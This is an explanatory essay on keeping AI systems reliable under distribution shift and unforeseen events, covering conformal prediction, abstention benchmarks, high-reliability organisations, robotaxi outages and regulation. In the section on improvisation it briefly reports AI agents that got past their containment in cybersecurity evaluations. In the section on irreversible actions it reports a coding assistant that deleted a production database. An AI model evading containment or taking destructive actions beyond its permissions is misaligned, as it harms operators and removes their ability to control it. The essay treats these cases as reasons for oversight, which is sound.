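Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the sets of diagnoses its system lists contain the right one. It takes 99 labelled X-rays that were not used for training and gives each an error score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. It then finds the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, then for each new X-ray the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.2.

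The guarantee assumes that the new X-ray comes from the same distribution as the other 99. Its error score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the list includes the correct diagnosis. This holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model will produce long lists.

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the same cases would be equally probable in any order. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. The guarantee is also an average, so a system could meet a 90% target while failing on every case of a rare disease. If a new disease isn't among the model's categories, no threshold can put it on the list.

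Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, applied related methods to AI summaries of medical records. One part of their system flags statements that the original record does not support. It chooses a threshold for which

(documents with an unflagged error + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If the limit, α, is 15%, at most 14 of 99 calibration documents may contain an unflagged error. Another part shows the reviewer important sentences that the summary seems to have left out, and is meant to miss no more than 15% of them on average.

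To test the effect of distribution shift, Bedi and colleagues applied the omission threshold from each of five datasets to the other four without adjusting it. The thresholds met the 15% target in 19 of 20 transfers and narrowly missed it in the other, at 15.5%. This is encouraging, but the guarantee did not cover any of these transfers. The thresholds had room for error because they were cautious, missing only 2% to 10% of omissions on their own datasets. With thresholds this cautious, reviewers would have to look at 62% to 72% of the original sentences in the three datasets with the longest records.

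The thresholds for unsupported statements were less dependable when document length changed. Bedi and colleagues set a threshold on the shorter records in a collection of hospital discharge documents and then used it on the longer ones, where 17.5% of summaries contained an unflagged error. Longer documents offer more opportunities for a mistake. Withholding whole summaries would also have controlled the risk, but it would have meant rejecting 28% to 84% of them. The system instead flagged 8% to 24% of sentences.

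### Detecting a change over many inputs

A detector that raises too many false alarms to be reliable on single inputs can still reveal a change across many inputs. With a false alarm rate of 5%, operators should expect about 50 alarms per 1,000 familiar inputs, with a standard deviation of about 7. If 5% of inputs become novel and the detector catches 95% of those, the expected number rises to 95, and a count that high is very unlikely to occur by chance.

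If 1 input in 1,000 is novel, the expected number of alarms per 1,000 inputs rises only from 50 to 50.9. Operators would need about 530,000 inputs, about 530 of them novel, before the excess reached three standard deviations. Counting alarms is therefore useful for detecting a lasting change in the data but not a single disastrous event.

AI systems that take actions need to detect unfamiliar inputs quickly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Corrupted observations were easy to detect, but changes in how the spacecraft responded to its controls were harder. The method that detected these changes best involved a trade-off with delay.

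Operators' options for handling a shift depend on which part of the distribution has changed. Priye and colleagues studied this with a classifier that sorts users' requests by purpose and should decline those outside its scope. About 6% of requests were out of scope in the data used to set the thresholds. When the researchers increased this to 30%, the share of accepted answers that were right fell to 75.3%, below the 90% target. Reweighting the old data to match the new frequencies raised it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. This result also required knowing the new frequencies exactly. With estimated frequencies, the system answered 68.7% of requests and got 86.7% of those right.

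Reweighting cannot repair concept shift, because a change in P(y | x) alone does not alter the distribution of inputs. Priye and colleagues simulated concept shift by turning some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors. When they changed 5% of those answers, new labels restored the share of correct answers to 91.3%, but coverage, the share of inputs the system answered, fell to 51.7%. At 10%, the system stopped answering.

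In one test, a monitor that had the correct labels for 5% of the traffic caught a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Such a shift is hard to detect in a small sample because it adds only two or three errors per 100 labelled answers. If the usual error rate were 5%, the number of errors would vary by about that much by chance.

### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

What counts as novel is fairly clear for a classifier with 1,000 categories. A language model trained on much of the web has no such list, and almost any long prompt contains a combination of words that was not in its training data. Novel wording is also a poor sign of difficulty. A model may easily write a poem about a penguin who audits submarines but be unable to answer a question about yesterday's weather in a small town. Checking whether the model has the information it needs is often more useful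 than checking whether the prompt is new.

Unusual inputs are still a problem for models trained on a lot of data. *OODBench* (2026) used 40,000 pairs of unusual objects and their categories to test models that take both images and text. The models performed notably worse on these pairs, even when the categories were common.

A language model can abstain by writing that it doesn't know. The 2025 benchmark AbstentionBench tests this with questions that have no proper answer, such as ones that leave out necessary information. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 of its prompts, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. Without the answerable prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

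*PhantomBench* (2026) reports that AbstentionBench found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, and that other work found that training for helpfulness discourages models from declining unanswerable questions. *PhantomBench* itself tests models on concepts that do not exist, and found that their behaviour on these questions reliably indicates how they handle rare real concepts. This gives developers a practical test, because they can invent as many concepts as they like, whereas real concepts that a model has barely seen are hard to find.

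Some models seem to have useful information about their limits that does not appear in their answers. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks models physics questions about videos, found that the models internally encode the need to abstain but do not express it. Under its strict scoring, a model that says it is not entirely sure but thinks the object goes left has answered rather than abstained. In text models, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) found a similar internal signal that compares the model's tendency to begin an answer with its tendency to begin an admission of ignorance.

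Training may bring this information out. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* rewarded a model for writing "I don't know" and stated the size of that reward in each prompt. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing and abstaining earns 0.6, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 60%. Users could then ask for more caution when mistakes would be serious by stating a higher reward for abstaining. This works only if the model estimates its chance of being right correctly. If it wrongly puts that chance at 95% on an unfamiliar question, it will answer even when abstaining earns 0.8.

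## How can operators limit the harm from events nobody foresaw?

Operators can limit how much damage a system can do and train people to notice trouble early, even though they can't test for an event nobody has imagined and a detector may miss it when it happens. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that the software and the organisation using it have to be reliable as a single system.

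One of his examples is the USS Vincennes, an American warship with an automated defence system called Aegis. The system and its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker, and the ship shot it down, killing 290 people. The US Navy then changed how crews work on Aegis cruisers, using lessons from organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents.

### High-reliability organisations

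Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied such organisations, including nuclear power plants, air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Dietterich describes five habits that these organisations share.

People in these organisations pay attention to small failures. They assume that the system can fail in ways they haven't seen, and they treat a long quiet period as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. An AI deployment would therefore have to record near misses as well as accidents. In his slides, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich defines a near miss as a case where

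U(s′) ≪ U(s)

A near miss is an event that ended safely but would have ended badly if conditions or actions had differed slightly a moment earlier. Suppose a driverless car passes a cyclist safely but would have hit her if she had swerved by half a metre. The trip would appear as a success in an ordinary log. To record it as a near miss, the software needs a model of what the swerve would have caused.

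They are also reluctant to simplify, so they hire people with different backgrounds so that somebody will question the obvious explanation. When Epic's sepsis alerts rose in 2020, for instance, the obvious explanation was that patients were sicker, but that accounted for only part of the rise. Dietterich wants AI systems to combine different models for the same reason.

A third habit is awareness of operations, which means a small group always knows what the system is doing and why. Software can undermine this awareness by hiding a growing problem. On Colgan Air flight 3407, the autopilot compensated for ice without the pilots realising, then returned control to them, and the plane crashed.

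Teams become more resilient by rehearsing surprises and learning to combine familiar procedures in new ways. For example, a hospital could switch off its X-ray model for a day to check that the radiologists can manage without it.

Finally, these organisations defer to expertise. In a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem decides, regardless of rank, and anyone can halt operations. An AI system would need to refer each problem to the right person, and its operator would have to let a night-shift worker stop the system without finding a manager first.

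Dietterich graded how well existing AI methods supported these habits, with A the best grade and F a fail.

| Task | AI alone | AI with a human team |
|---|---|---|
| Know the current situation | A | C |
| Detect anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explain them | D | D |
| Improvise a solution | F | D |

Adding people lowered the first grade because of poor interfaces and communication. The F for improvisation predates today's AI agents, which can often find a way around a broken tool. But the same ability may also let them get around safeguards. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems.

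Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI in a high-risk setting unless the surrounding organisation can be highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events, where it found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms were wrong. That is about 179 alarms per event, few enough for a team to check each one, but an officer with the same software in a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, has no time to check an alarm.

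### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) summarises his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), written partly in response to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, as predicting catastrophic failures in hazardous systems with "complex and tightly coupled" interactions. Complex means that parts interact in ways the designers did not expect, and tightly coupled means that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were unavoidable, even if they were rare.

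Pan and colleagues give an example of a complex interaction in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part seems to have failed, so testing each part separately might not reveal the problem.

Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of organisation. The surprises that complex systems produce are better handled by people on the spot, but when failures spread fast, as they do in tightly coupled systems, a central plan that everyone follows at once works better. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), high-reliability organisations manage both by letting local staff make decisions while setting policy, culture and goals centrally.

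Accident records can't easily settle the disagreement, because Perrow's supporters can say that an organisation with a clean record may still have an accident, and his critics can say that an organisation that had one was not really highly reliable. The research on good habits also started from organisations with good records, so it does not show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. But an operator can act on Perrow's view by loosening the coupling, without accepting that accidents are inevitable. If half of a taxi fleet depended on one cloud service and half on another, the loss of one service would stop only half the cars.

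### Operational limits

Testing mainly lowers the chance of failures that engineers thought to test for. Operators have more control over how much harm an unforeseen failure does than over whether it happens. Pan and colleagues treat recoverability as a separate part of reliability, which depends on whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, and how quickly. If an agent corrupts ten records a minute, stopping it after ten minutes instead of three hours leaves 100 bad records instead of 1,800, whatever the cause.

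An operational design domain limits severity by keeping a system out of conditions its developers did not prepare it for. Pan and colleagues would also specify an AI agent's intended users, inputs and tools. Operators can enforce some of these limits without relying on the model's judgement, for example with a map boundary or a top speed. Other limits require the system to recognise that it has left its domain. For example, a car can't stay off flooded roads if it doesn't recognise a flood. The list of conditions may also be incomplete. A domain defined only by roads, weather and hours would not have excluded the San Francisco blackout.

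### When stopping is dangerous

Many systems have a fallback state, a simple and supposedly safe condition they enter when something goes wrong. For a driverless car, this often means stopping. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu stopped in Wuhan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

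Police blamed a system malfunction without giving details. The Chinese news site iFeng, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk" response of stopping in place. Several other vehicles then rear-ended stopped taxis. Police reported no injuries.

Stopping may be safest for an automated car on a quiet side street, but on a ring road it may be safer to continue slowly to the next exit. To do that, the car must keep driving well with whatever still works. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June, would require automated cars to use their onboard systems to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote help. Software agents can face the same problem, since halting halfway through a transfer between two databases may leave both wrong.

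### When human help runs out

The screen in one Wuhan robotaxi displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

Waymo's remote staff also fell behind in the San Francisco blackout. Suppose one remote worker serves 20 cars, each car normally needs help once every two hours, and each request takes two minutes. The worker is busy a third of the time. Now suppose a blackout makes each car need help after every 10 minutes of driving. The worker can still handle only 30 requests an hour, so each car gets help once every 40 minutes, driving for 10 of those minutes and sitting still for the other 30.

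With five cars per worker, the staff could just keep up, but the company would need four times as many workers, who would be idle more than 90% of the time on a normal day. California state senator Dave Cortese has proposed a law limiting how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. Such a limit would help in a blackout, but not if the cars lost contact with their operators.

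### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose a taxi company provides 500,000 rides a week and tries an update on 2% of them for a week. If the update fails on one ride in 100, the trial causes about 100 failures, compared with 5,000 in a full release. But if the update fails on one ride in 100,000, the trial has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem.

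A short trial might have missed Waymo's school bus defect, because the first known violation came 33 days after the update. A small trial is also unlikely to reveal problems that depend on fleet size, such as a shortage of remote staff, and a summer trial will not show how a car handles snow.

### Irreversible actions

Operators can let an AI agent take reversible actions freely and require approval for the rest. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's but restricting its access like an untrusted account's. A separate program that the agent can't alter or switch off should check each action before it takes effect. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database, which it could not have done through an account without permission to delete.

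Approval works only if people read what they approve. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 20 are irreversible, checking those 20 for two minutes each takes 40 minutes. Checking all 1,000 would take more than 33 hours, so staff would probably start approving them unread. The operator also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. They can restore an edited file from a backup, but they can't take back a private document the agent has emailed to a stranger. Steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together, so Pan and colleagues want monitors to check sequences of actions as well as single ones.

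### Backups that fail together

A backup helps most when it does not fail for the same reasons as the main system. Suppose a model and its backup each fail on 1% of cases, and a tenth of each model's failures come from a cause they share. Both then fail on about one case in 900, compared with one in 10,000 if their failures were independent:

0.1% + (0.9%)² ≈ 0.108%

Adding a third model with the same weakness lowers this only to about 0.100%, because the shared cause still defeats all three.

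Pan and colleagues report evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together. Buying a second model from another company as a backup may help less than expected, since different companies' models often failed for the same reason in the tests of visual intuition. A better backup is one that works differently from the model, such as a fixed limit on an agent's spending or a nurse who examines the patient before seeing the model's score.

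### Do these measures reduce harm?

Incident reports let operators learn from one another's failures. But Pan and colleagues note that public records of AI agents' failures, like the filings on Waymo's freeway incidents, usually leave out how much people used the system, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them.

Companies testing driverless cars in California reported both miles driven and "disengagements", when a car left automated mode, so Pan and colleagues could calculate disengagements per mile. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. Waymo's fell by 2% a month, which could have been chance, and Zoox's did not fall. The improvement at Cruise and Pony AI is consistent with companies reporting failures and fixing them. But a company can also lower its rate by choosing easier routes, and the data don't show which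 repairs helped.

Evidence on most of the other safeguards is weaker. Pan and colleagues describe their recommended controls on agents' information, memory and actions as sound engineering practice, but acknowledge that nobody has measured how the controls affect reliability in the field. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes applying the five habits to AI agents and cites their use in reducing errors in human organisations. That is a reason to try them, but it doesn't show how well they work for AI. Waymo's low injury rate on city streets is good evidence for the safety of its operation as a whole, including remote staff and a limited service area, but it can't show how much each safeguard contributed.

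The case for hard limits depends less on such studies, because operators can calculate the maximum direct loss under a limit, which they can't do for a culture of vigilance. If a payment system really can't send more than $1,000 a day, its direct loss from unauthorised payments can't exceed $1,000 a day, whatever goes wrong with the model.

### Legal duties

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers may meet this requirement with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also address feedback loops in which its biased outputs become its later inputs. The article sets no numerical level of robustness and does not mention unforeseen events, though a good fail-safe plan could help with them.

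No company has to comply with Article 15 yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An X-ray model sold in July 2028 could therefore remain exempt even if the patients, scanners and diseases around it change.

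California's rules for driverless cars are more specific. Since April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has been able to limit how many cars a company runs, where and how fast they drive, and in what weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can also order a company to clear its cars from an area, and the company must direct them to leave within two minutes. That would work only if the cars could still receive instructions, which those in Wuhan could not.

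The rules also require a staged release, in which a company tests with a safety driver and then without one before offering a commercial service. The company must also submit a safety case, a document that presents evidence in at least 14 areas that the vehicle is safe. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) gives the minimum test distance for an ordinary car as 100,000 miles in total. By the rule of three, driving that distance without an injury crash shows only that the rate is below 30 per million miles, about eight times the human rate that Waymo uses for comparison. The decision to allow a commercial service therefore has to depend mostly on the safety case.

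*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to judge the catastrophic risk policies of companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. One of its seven criteria is robustness, which covers black swans and unknown unknowns. Assessors would check whether a policy has safety margins, uses several complementary methods, undergoes stress tests and receives regular updates, then grade it from A to F. To create a safety margin, a company might add safeguards before a model reaches the capability level that requires them.

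These are sensible questions about events that nobody can list. But Alaga and colleagues concede that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, so two assessors may give the same policy different grades. Assessors could also give too much credit for several tests that share a blind spot.

### The cost of caution

Alaga and colleagues also warn that the downsides of measures to increase robustness may outweigh the reduction in risk. By Waymo's own figures, a suspension that moved a million miles of travel to human drivers would lead to about three more injury crashes. Baidu's suspension in Wuhan lasted more than three months, but without a similar comparison for its cars, nobody can tell whether it prevented more harm than it caused.

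A short pause can be worthwhile even for a system that is usually safer than human drivers. If Waymo paused for a day in which it would have driven 100,000 miles, and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 0.3 more injury crashes at the average rates. That increase is reasonable to accept if the pause avoids a 20% chance of a mass failure that injures several people. But the average rates may not apply in a storm or a blackout, so the company would need figures for similar conditions.

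Narrow restrictions usually do less harm than broad ones. In November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but left them on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is strongest. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, so nobody can use it to calculate how many injuries the ban might cause. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban covers driverless testing as well as commercial service, so Waymo can't collect driverless miles on the state's freeways to show that a repair works.

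Dietterich's rule against deploying AI without a highly reliable organisation does not account for the harm that continues when AI is not deployed. Applied strictly, the rule might have kept Waymo's cars off city streets, where they have probably prevented hundreds of injury crashes. The rule is more convincing for weapons, where one mistake can kill hundreds of people.
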